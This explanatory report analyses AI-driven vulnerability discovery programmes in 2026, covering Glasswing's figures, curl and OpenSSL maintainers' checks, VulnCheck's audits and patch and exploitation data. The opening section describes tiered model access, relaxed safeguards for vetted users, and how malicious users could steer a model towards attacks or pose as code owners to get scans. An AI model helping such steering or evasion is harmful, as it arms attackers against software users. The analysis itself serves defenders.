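A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic therefore offers several levels of access:

- Glasswing partners can use a Mythos model directly, after meeting the security requirements.
- Security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic checks applicants and relaxes some safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for those it approves. In August 2026 it said that access to Mythos models would follow.
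- Customers of Claude Security can have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't give the model other instructions.
- Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5, which refuses cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders.

The third arrangement gives customers the model's findings but no direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A tool that returns only patches gives such a user much less help. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their own products in this way.

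This arrangement reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A list of flaws is useful to an attacker too, and someone could try to scan a copy of a widely used open-source program while claiming to own it. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures against abuse in the partner products, but doesn't describe the measures in detail.

The case for restricting access is that defenders need a head start. If a few organisations can fix the most important software before attackers get a similar model, everyone who uses that software benefits, even those without access to the model. The head start may be short, though. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. By September, five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had surpassed Mythos Preview's published results on exploit benchmarks, although the released version refuses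 to write exploits.

Restricted access also leaves many defenders out. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand in need by that estimate. A hospital benefits when a partner repairs the operating system on its computers, but not when the flaw is in software its own staff wrote. European organisations got access to Mythos only after a standoff, according to The Next Web.

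Claude Security has narrowed this gap since August, but only for organisations that buy Anthropic's Enterprise plan and pay for the scans. OpenAI has an access programme for security teams it has vetted. Both companies decide who counts as a legitimate defender, and a small or unfamiliar organisation may struggle to prove that it is one.

### Glasswing's open-source figures

Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source searches. These are the figures for 2 November 2026, with explanations based on the definitions in *About this dashboard* (2026):

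| Stage | Findings | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that an outside security firm has checked |
| Valid | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firm judged to be real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Valid findings sent to maintainers |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | Findings that Anthropic sent directly |
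| All reports | 5,087 | Both kinds of report, covering 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that got a response from the maintainer |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws that the maintainers have since fixed |

The true-positive rate of 94.2% is the 6,009 valid findings divided by the 6,376 reviewed. Only about a sixth of the candidates were reviewed, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, so they are not a random sample. The rate for the other 31,590 could be higher or lower.

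The 6,009 valid findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. A trial of OSS Scanner shows the effect of counting duplicates as valid. Security testers assessed 97 findings, across 48 projects, that the model had rated high or critical. Only one was invalid, so the true-positive rate was 99% by Anthropic's usual definition. But another 11 were duplicates, so only 85 (88%) met the company's criteria for reporting.

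Anthropic has reported 1,862 findings through the outside firms, less than a third of the 6,009 those firms judged valid. Some of the rest are duplicates and others haven't been reported yet, but the company doesn't give a breakdown.

The number of patches is low for a programme of this size. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

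The first reason no longer explains what happened to the early reports. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and 97 of them had patches. By November all those reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, maintainers would have patched only 39% of it. The true share is probably lower, since some patches must belong to later reports. It could be higher if Anthropic missed many unannounced fixes or if many of the early reports turned out to be duplicates.

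Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. By then they had patched 75 of the 530 it had reported. An average based on those 75 would leave out the flaws that were taking longer, so two weeks is probably far too short.

### How serious the flaws are

By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these:

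| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

More than a third of the findings the model rated as serious were therefore less serious than rated, or not real. This is much worse than in the earlier set of 198 reports, where experts' severity ratings matched the model's 89% of the time. The two measures aren't identical, but the larger sample is the better guide to how reliable the model's ratings are.

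From these results, Anthropic estimated that its searches had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws, which is 62.4% of 6,202. The estimate assumes that unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate as checked ones. It is too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing findings.

Anthropic announced in May that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. This is the programme's best-known figure, but it is harder to assess because Anthropic didn't explain who had rated the flaws or how many had been checked. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, and those were as reliable as in open-source code, about 6,200 of the 10,000 would actually be high or critical severity. It is also unclear whether the total includes Anthropic's own findings, because Anthropic credits it to itself and its partners in one part of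 the announcement and to the partners alone in another.

### Reports that no outside firm had checked

About 63% of the reports that maintainers had received by November came directly from Anthropic. In some cases the maintainers had asked for everything the model found. The 94.2% rate doesn't apply to these 3,225 reports, because it covers only the findings the firms reviewed.

Duplicates were a problem in this group. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. The November total, which excluded duplicates and withdrawn findings, was 3,225. If both figures count the same kind of report, about a third of the reports were removed from the total after maintainers had received them.

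Even correct reports take time to handle. An ImageMagick maintainer told Microsoft and GitHub that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that pace, maintainers would need roughly 1,600 to 3,200 hours just to read and understand the 3,225 direct reports.

Some maintainers think the reports are worth the time. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that he now considered Anthropic's, including the unreviewed ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm the flaw right away. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that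 other maintainers, including curl's developers, have been less impressed.

### Checking first and reporting less

Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports in the MDASH pilot. By 15 November, the pilot's six projects had fixed 55 of the reported flaws but released only 14 of the fixes.

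Because the staff removed duplicates as well as false findings, the reduction from thousands to 99 doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. They may also have dropped real flaws that were too minor to report or too hard to confirm in the time they had.

Other programmes that check findings by hand also report high repair rates:

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDASH pilot, six projects | 99 | 55 | 56% |
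| MDASH on the Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| Glasswing, open-source software | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The Linux figures come from *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2026) by Zhang, a Microsoft researcher. His team also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary account full control of a Linux machine. GitHub's security team claims an even higher rate for its AI-assisted audits. Peter Stöckli, a researcher there, told Help Net Security in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that maintainers fix 95% of the flaws the team reports. He attributes this to clear demonstrations of each flaw and to researchers who answer questions, work with the maintainers on a fix and help test it.

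These comparisons favour careful checking, but they don't prove that it caused the difference. Microsoft sent an average of 17 reports to each project in the pilot, and all six projects had received security funding. Anthropic dealt with 680 projects, many of which may have had nobody available to handle the reports. The fairest test would compare patches for checked and unchecked reports, but Anthropic's summary doesn't separate them. Even if all 629 patches came from the 1,862 checked reports, the repair rate for those reports would be 34%, well below Microsoft's.

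The pilot also shows that "fixed" can mean different things. Developers often add a fix to the project's code weeks before they release a new version, and ordinary users don't get it until the release. Anthropic's figures are ambiguous because one of its definitions of "patched" requires a released fix, while the other requires only that a patch has "landed".

### Which figures outsiders can check

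A self-reported count is most reliable when it counts things anyone can check, such as CVE entries or the public code changes that fixed flaws. Once Anthropic reveals the details of a finding, outsiders can also check them against the fingerprint in its public ledger, but a match doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, about a fifth of the number of candidates.

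Other figures have to be taken on trust. Microsoft announced in May that MDASH had found 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical, and that it had patched them all. But iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that the company didn't say how many candidates its staff had to sort through or how many were false. Finding the 16 real flaws would have taken far more checking if there were 20,000 candidates than if there were 20.

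Microsoft published a controlled test in which MDASH found all 21 flaws the company had planted in unreleased software and raised no false alarms. The software was new to the models because Microsoft had used it only in job interviews. The result is good evidence that MDASH can find such flaws in a small, unfamiliar program, but much weaker evidence of how well it works on Windows, where nobody knows how many flaws remain.

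The companies also choose which figures to publish, and they sell the models that found the flaws. A total may grow because a model has improved, or only because the company has scanned more code. None of the totals shows how many of the flaws other researchers would have found anyway.

### Why companies fix their own code faster

The most impressive repair figures come from organisations that searched their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as in version 148, when it used Claude Opus 4.6. This is stronger evidence than a count of candidate flaws, because Mozilla's developers judged these flaws worth fixing and released the fixes. The increase may be partly due to extra staff time and computing power, as well as the better model.

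Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems in the first weeks of Glasswing, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its engineers considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the rate or the number of bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

Claude Security's customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. This is over three times as many as the open-source maintainers in Glasswing had patched by November. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't say how many customers took part or how serious the flaws were. The total might also include quick changes to internal tools that no attacker could reach.

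Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A company can assign the work to paid engineers who know the code, and it doesn't have to convince outsiders that the flaw is real. In an open-source project, the same few people often have to check the report, write the fix and publish the new version. Most of them are unpaid, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation security project.

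An open-source fix also has to work for users the maintainers have never met, some of whom may rely on the behaviour the patch changes. A company usually knows which of its systems use the code and can test them together. If it runs the software on its own servers, it can protect its customers by installing the fix there. The maintainers of an open-source library can only release a new version and wait for others to install it.

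## What maintainers and outside analysts found when they checked

The maintainers of curl have published the most detailed outside check of findings from AI tools. They assessed three batches between May and November 2026 and published their verdict on each report in the last batch.

Curl is a hard target because its developers have fuzzed its code, about 176,000 lines of C, for years. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs in the eight to ten months before the first batch. Any later tool was therefore searching code whose easiest flaws had already been fixed.

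### Mythos's five findings in May

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Claude Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but weeks later he still didn't have it. Someone who already had the model scanned curl for him instead, and he received the report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to the report, confirmation meant reading the source code a second time, which is a weaker check than running a test that triggers the flaw.

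Curl's security team spent several hours on the five findings. One was a low-severity vulnerability, and one was an ordinary bug. The other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, so the team counted them as false positives. None of the five was a memory error that threatened security, the kind of flaw a tool can confirm most easily. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, and very few of those were false positives.

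Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. He also wrote that AI tools in general are much better at finding flaws than older analysers, and that any project that hasn't used them will probably find a huge number when it does. His verdict on Mythos is based on one scan of one unusually clean project. He doesn't describe the instructions the model received, and it might have done better with a different harness.

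### Empty lists in August, then 29 reports

On 24 August Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Only three CVEs were waiting for the next release. AISLE, a security company, then ran its own system on curl and sent 29 reports within days. Curl's team accepted six as vulnerabilities that warranted CVEs, all low severity, and fixed them in version 8.22.0 at the start of September.

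This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort works for AISLE, which sells code audits, and his article ends with an offer of one. The comparison still has strengths because, by his account, Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE ran its search, and curl's maintainers decided which reports were vulnerabilities. Judging by the CVE titles, five of the six vulnerabilities were logic errors in how curl checks certificates or handles cookies, and one was a memory error.

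The six-to-zero result Fort presents is accurate for a few days in August, but it compares the tools poorly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had already searched curl, and the maintainers had fixed what they found. The zero counts only what one more scan added. Codex Security had contributed to the earlier bug fixes, and Mythos had found its one vulnerability in May. AISLE had also scanned curl before, which makes its six new findings more impressive. But Fort doesn't say how much computing each search used, or what the maintainers decided about his other 23 reports.

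### OSS Scanner's 45 reports in November

A curl maintainer signed the project up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. It also reported 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed two weeks later.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how he posted the 45 reports as public issues over several days, to soften the effect on the team. The maintainers then reached a first verdict on each:

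| Curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The five vulnerabilities include the one the model had rated medium. The advice in the completely wrong report would have replaced curl's correct code with code that contained the reported vulnerability.

Anthropic told maintainers that its strongest models, including Claude Mythos, would write these reports, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. So a service that uses Mythos found 41 real problems in curl less than three months after a Mythos scan of curl returned no findings. Curl's developers may have introduced some of the problems since August, and the August scan may have left out ordinary bugs. Even so, a scan that returns no findings is weak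 evidence that a program has no flaws left.

### How one batch gives both 11% and 91%

The 45 reports produce two very different success rates, depending on what counts as a success:

vulnerability rate = 5 ÷ 45 = 11%

real-problem rate = (5 + 36) ÷ 45 = 91%

Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% is closer in meaning to the second, because it includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. An outside firm using that definition might have accepted most of curl's 36 ordinary bugs. If so, curl's results roughly match Anthropic's figure. But a reader who takes "true positive" to mean "vulnerability" would expect about 42 vulnerabilities from the batch instead of five.

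Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought they labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. This matters because maintainers have to look at a claimed vulnerability before other work. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year. Help Net Security reported at the launch that Anthropic had warned that the scanner might misunderstand a project's security assumptions.

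The vulnerability rate is low partly because curl has been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now classes more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Under its older standard, more than five of the 45 findings might have qualified. The 11% rate is consistent with the 88% from Anthropic's trial of the scanner, because that trial covered only findings rated high or critical, and the model rated none of curl's 45 above medium.

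The batch took a lot of work. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study an overlong report and write the fix. On 18 November, 11 of the reported bugs had still not been dealt with. Most were problems no user had ever run into. Stenberg welcomes the fixes, but says curl may reconsider its participation if later batches are equally trivial.

### The load on OpenSSL and Linux, and the end of some bounties

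OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine. In 12 months the project received just over 400 vulnerability reports, 43 of which led to a published CVE.

That is roughly one in ten, close to curl's 11%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenSSL's reports come from many people and tools, and the project doesn't say how many of the rest described ordinary bugs. It says a rejected report takes about as much expert time as an accepted one, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that something can't be exploited than that it can. At the ImageMagick maintainer's pace of 30 minutes to an hour per report, reading 70 messages would take 35 to 70 hours.

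Good reports add to this load too, because each valid report needs an engineer who knows the code. OpenSSL's Anton Arapov praised Anthropic's reports, but that doesn't contradict the project's complaint about volume.

Two well-known bounty programmes have stopped paying for reports. According to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*, curl ended its HackerOne bounty earlier in 2026 because its developers believed the money attracted badly researched and sometimes invented reports. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source software bounty on 1 October 2026, after a large increase in invalid and irrelevant reports, and will reassess the programme in early 2027. Many of the reports to Google were apparently AI-generated.

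The closures are better evidence about people who submit unchecked AI output for money than about Glasswing or OSS Scanner. By May, Stenberg was describing a flood of high-quality reports to curl from security researchers who use AI well, so the number of reports is now a bigger problem for the project than invented ones.

Linux developers disagree less about AI-assisted bug reports than their best-known remarks suggest. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", TechRadar reports. He complained mainly about duplicates, since many people run the same AI tools and report the same flaws, including ones developers have already fixed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, wrote of the company Aisle's work, in a post that Fort quotes, "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow". He said he was seeing the same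 pattern in Linux as Stenberg had seen in curl, but gave no figures. Linux developers have also fixed most of the flaws Microsoft's researchers reported, which suggests careful work is welcome.

### VulnCheck's audits of Glasswing

Curl's maintainers could judge only the reports they received, and outsiders assessing Glasswing as a whole have to rely on the records Anthropic publishes. Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that something about the data seemed "fishy". The security company VulnCheck has compared Anthropic's disclosure ledger with its dashboard and with public advisories. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and how attackers use them, so it gains attention when it shows that others' figures are unreliable.

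Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, has published three of these audits. The June figures come from Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the September figures from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

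| | June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries marked fixed | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Ledger entries marked duplicate | Not given | 2 | 1,654 |
| Ledger entries withdrawn | Not given | 245 | 419 |

VulnCheck's own November table gives 1,670 duplicates, which it doesn't reconcile with the 1,654 in its text.

Some of Garrity's criticisms are hard to dispute. In June he found ten flaws that remained unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day limit. In September he found 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which can happen when a finding waits too long in a queue. In one such case, AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. Anthropic's records were also inconsistent in September, with 70 entries in its list of CVEs and 82 in its main ledger.

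Other criticisms go too far. Maintainers could fix only the flaws they had been told about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to them. VulnCheck instead compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a "staggering failure".

VulnCheck also misreads the 1,654 duplicates as flaws that other people found and fixed while Anthropic waited. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that describes the same bug as another of the company's own findings, so the duplicates are evidence that its agents reported the same flaws repeatedly and that the company noticed late. Flaws that somebody else had already reported belong among the 419 withdrawn entries, along with findings Anthropic retracted and entries it replaced after editing their details. The ledger's totals don't show how many of the 419 were mistakes.

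VulnCheck's argument about the curl results involves the same confusion. On 9 November, VulnCheck cited those results as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate, because curl's maintainers had classed 19 of the 34 reports then public as something other than vulnerabilities. Most of those 19 reports turned out to describe real bugs, which is consistent with that rate.

Garrity also keeps his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, which he compiles from CVE records, security advisories, Linux code changes and the ledger. In November it had 442 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, which is a small share for such a heavily publicised programme. Maintainers have fixed more flaws than the list includes, because many fixes never get a CVE.

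### Why Anthropic counts 629 patches and its ledger shows 217

Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patched flaws on 2 November, nearly three times the 217 that VulnCheck found marked as fixed in the ledger.

The definitions may partly explain this. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report or published an advisory. The ledger names the project only when the disclosure window closes, and Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. A flaw patched in October could therefore be among the 629 while its ledger entry showed only that Anthropic had reported it. This is a guess, because Anthropic's glossary doesn't define the ledger's "fixed" label.

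The usual 45-day waiting period doesn't explain the gap well. In early September, Garrity found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 fixed entries in the ledger. For any flaw patched by 8 September, the usual wait ended by 23 October. If the wait caused most of the gap, the ledger should have shown about 421 fixed entries on 2 November, but it had gained only 15 since early September. Anthropic may have extended the wait for some flaws, merged others as duplicates or failed to update the ledger, but it hasn't published enough detail to tell.

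The true number of fixes is probably above 217. Projects usually publish a CVE together with a fix, and both available CVE counts exceed 217, though neither confirms the figure of 629. Anthropic counts 230 CVE records for findings in its ledger, but some are for flaws that don't have a patch yet. VulnCheck counts 442, which may include flaws that Anthropic's researchers reported outside this programme.

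Among Anthropic's explanations for the low number of patches, the most relevant to this gap is that some fixes are not announced. This would explain why an outsider searching for advisories misses some fixes, but not why the company's own ledger omits fixes that its dashboard counts. Anthropic said in May that it uses Claude to scan for unannounced fixes, so some of the 629 may depend on the model's judgement that a code change repaired the reported flaw.

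Anthropic also blames a shortage of people to check findings, and this explanation is well supported. In June Garrity calculated that, at the pace of the first two months, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report everything its models had found. The backlog of unreported candidates grew from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November. People still have to check these candidates, many of which would be rejected.

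### Why maintainers rate the flaws as less serious

Some ledger entries carry severity ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainer. In September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. So for at least 40% of the flaws, Claude's rating was high or critical and the maintainer's was lower.

The outside firms that Anthropic pays agree with Claude much more often. On the 2 November dashboard, the firms and Claude gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. Claude rated 77% of the findings high or critical, and the firms rated 76% high or critical.

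This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the comparison leaves out findings that the firms rejected. It covers only findings in the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The firms upheld 96% of the model's high and critical ratings in this selected group, compared with 62.4% in the May results, which included the rejected findings.

Maintainers' ratings typically appear in published advisories, so a flaw that a maintainer considered too minor for an advisory has no rating to compare. The gap across all reports could therefore be wider than in Garrity's figures. He doesn't say how many flaws had both ratings.

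Anthropic explains the disagreement by noting that projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have access to when it rates a flaw. Curl, for instance, rarely uses its higher ratings. Garrity suspects that the model applies a generic standard and would do better with instructions from an expert in severity. He can't test this because the ledger omits the factors behind each score, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the machine.

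Maintainers usually know best how people use their software and which inputs an attacker can control. But they aren't neutral, since a serious vulnerability means urgent work and may embarrass the project. Anthropic's policy for 2026 is still generally to accept the maintainer's severity rating when the two disagree. From January 2027, the company's deadlines will depend on severity, so an inflated rating that nobody corrected could leave a maintainer with 15 fewer days.

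## Patching and attack data: whether software users are safer

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find flaws in PHP that let an outsider run code on WordPress and Drupal websites without logging in. They reported the flaws on 24 August. According to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, PHP's developers acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patched versions on 21 October, so website owners had no patch to install for 58 days after Wiz reported the flaws.

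After a fix is released, developers may still have to copy it into older versions, and companies that build on the software have to adopt it before their users can install it.

### Releases and older versions

Fixes can wait a long time for a release, as most did in Microsoft and GitHub's pilot. A maintainer quoted on Hacker News wrote that GitHub now also takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days, so the project's fixes go out marked "CVE-PENDING". A company whose scanner looks up CVE numbers may miss these fixes.

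Many users stay on an old version because a new one might break their systems. Projects therefore maintain several versions, each in its own branch of the code, and patch each branch, as *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) explains. Copying a fix from the main branch to an older one is called backporting.

Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca searched public projects for fixes that were in the main branch but not in the latest release. In the podcast episode *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he said his scans had produced thousands of results. Most of the developers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the code change often named the security advisory. But copying fixes into a release, known as backporting, is mostly manual work, and small teams forget it or set up automation that they never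 use. Attackers can then read the fix in the project's public history while users of the latest release are still vulnerable. Nisimi's count shows that these gaps are common, but it doesn't measure what share of all fixes is left out of releases.

### Software that depends on the patched code

In May 2026, one release of the networking library Netty fixed 12 vulnerabilities. Every company that uses Netty then had to find its affected programs, test them with the new version and deploy them, according to Kumari's (2026) *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, an account of a report by IBM and Red Hat.

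The two companies cite a study in which serious flaws in applications took an average of 54.81 days to fix. In another study, half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days. The studies measured different things, but a longer delay for third-party components makes sense, because a company may not know that other software it uses contains the component.

Some systems never get the update. Orca Security reports, from data on 1,079 organisations, that 46.20% are still exposed to Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that became public in 2021 (Williams, 2026, *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*). One unpatched server may be enough to count an organisation as exposed, so the share of vulnerable machines could be far lower.

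Updating immediately has its own risk, because attackers sometimes publish malicious versions of popular libraries. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use some libraries within a day of their release. A company that waits a few days is more likely to avoid a malicious version, but it leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

### Installation

The best figures on patch installation cover flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Companies have the most reason to fix these quickly. Qualys, which sells vulnerability management software, analysed more than a billion anonymised records for telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the results, which count each occurrence of a flaw separately. CyberScoop reports that Verizon also looked at whether more than 13,000 organisations had fixed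 each flaw completely.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |
| Occurrences fixed before CISA listed the flaw (Qualys) | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Listed flaws that organisations fixed completely (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a complete fix (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |

Qualys also reports a median of nine days from detecting an occurrence to closing it, which seems to conflict with Verizon's 43 days. The figures probably differ because a few slow machines delay a complete fix. If a company patches 95 of its 100 computers within nine days and the last five on day 43, its typical computer is patched within nine days, but the complete fix takes 43.

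The nine-day median didn't change in 2025, but the number of occurrences rose from 296 million to 527 million, and companies couldn't keep up. Some of this growth may reflect Qualys scanning more machines. Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process that needs human approval can go. But the share of flaws still open after 28 days had fallen in each of the two years before 2025, so it is too early to call this a fixed limit. Qualys endorses the idea, but it also sells automation that would get around such a limit.

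All these figures predate Project Glasswing. They show that companies were already falling behind on the most urgent patches before AI programmes began to add to them, but they can't show whether those programmes have made users safer.

### How soon attacks follow publication

VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which is longer than CISA's. It draws on many sources and on decoy machines that VulnCheck runs to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, the decoys recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which CISA had listed. This comparison helps VulnCheck sell its data.

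For the first half of 2026, Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counts 495 flaws with a first known attack. The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), breaks them down by the time since the CVE entry came out:

| First known attack | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
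| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80, partly because a smaller share of the flaws were old. That part of the fall is not evidence that attackers exploit new flaws faster. The rest of the fall and the larger share of attacks within a month suggest that attackers may have become faster.

A more direct measure, the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication, has barely changed. It was roughly 200 for flaws published in the first half of 2026, close to Garrity's counts of 196 and 194 for 2024 and 2025. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the previous six months, so a smaller share of flaws was attacked early. The count for 2026 may still rise as evidence of more attacks comes in.

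*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident response company Mandiant, puts the average time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. In 2018 they began on average 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Mandiant's figure is a mean measured from the patch, while VulnCheck's is a median measured from the CVE entry. A few flaws that attackers knew about long before anyone else can greatly lower a mean. Suppose attackers first exploit two flaws 60 and 10 days before their patches, and three others 2, 10 and 23 days after theirs. The mean is minus seven days, even though three of the five flaws were first exploited after the patch.

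Installing patches faster can't protect users from a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. The main argument for searching with AI is that it can protect users by finding these flaws before attackers do. VulnCheck's 23% is only a rough measure of how many attacks use zero-days because, as Garrity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), some flaws appear in public advisories and are then attacked before they get a CVE entry.

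### Attacks on flaws that AI found

By November 2026, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. In July, Garrity had counted attacks on 14 (1.3%) of a wider group of 1,061 flaws found with AI help. He compared this with an overall rate of 1.4% and concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be attacked than others.

The overall rate is a poor comparison, though, because it divides all flaws newly seen under attack by the number of CVEs published in the same six months, and many of the attacked flaws were years old. AI-found flaws are mostly recent. Counting only attacks within 31 days of publication lowers the overall rate to about 0.6%. At that rate, two or three of 442 flaws would be attacked, compared with about six at 1.4%. Anthropic's two are therefore not unusually few for such recent flaws.

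There are also two possible explanations for why only two of the 442 flaws were attacked. Perhaps attackers would never have used the other 440. Or perhaps they would have used, for example, 40 flaws in total, but users installed patches in time to stop 38.

To tell whether patches are protecting users or attackers have little interest in the flaws, researchers need a comparison group of flaws that people found without AI, matched for severity, type of software and date of publication. They also need to monitor unpatched decoy machines. If attackers often try a flaw on the decoys but rarely succeed against real users, the patches are working. If nobody tries it, the flaw was probably unattractive. This kind of monitoring is possible, since VulnCheck's decoys have recorded attacks using four of the 14 exploited AI-found flaws.

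Decoys still can't show what would have happened if nobody had found the flaw. Anthropic could test this, because it has confirmed more flaws than it can report. It could choose at random which of several equally serious flaws to report first, then compare attacks on the two groups. But attacks are so rare that the test would need about 4,700 flaws in each group to reliably detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% in the share of flaws attacked. The two groups together would need more flaws than outside firms had confirmed for Anthropic by November.

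### Whether attackers would have found the same flaws

Fixing a flaw helps most if attackers would have found it anyway. If they wouldn't have, publishing the fix can do harm, because it shows them where the flaw was and they can attack people who haven't installed the fix.

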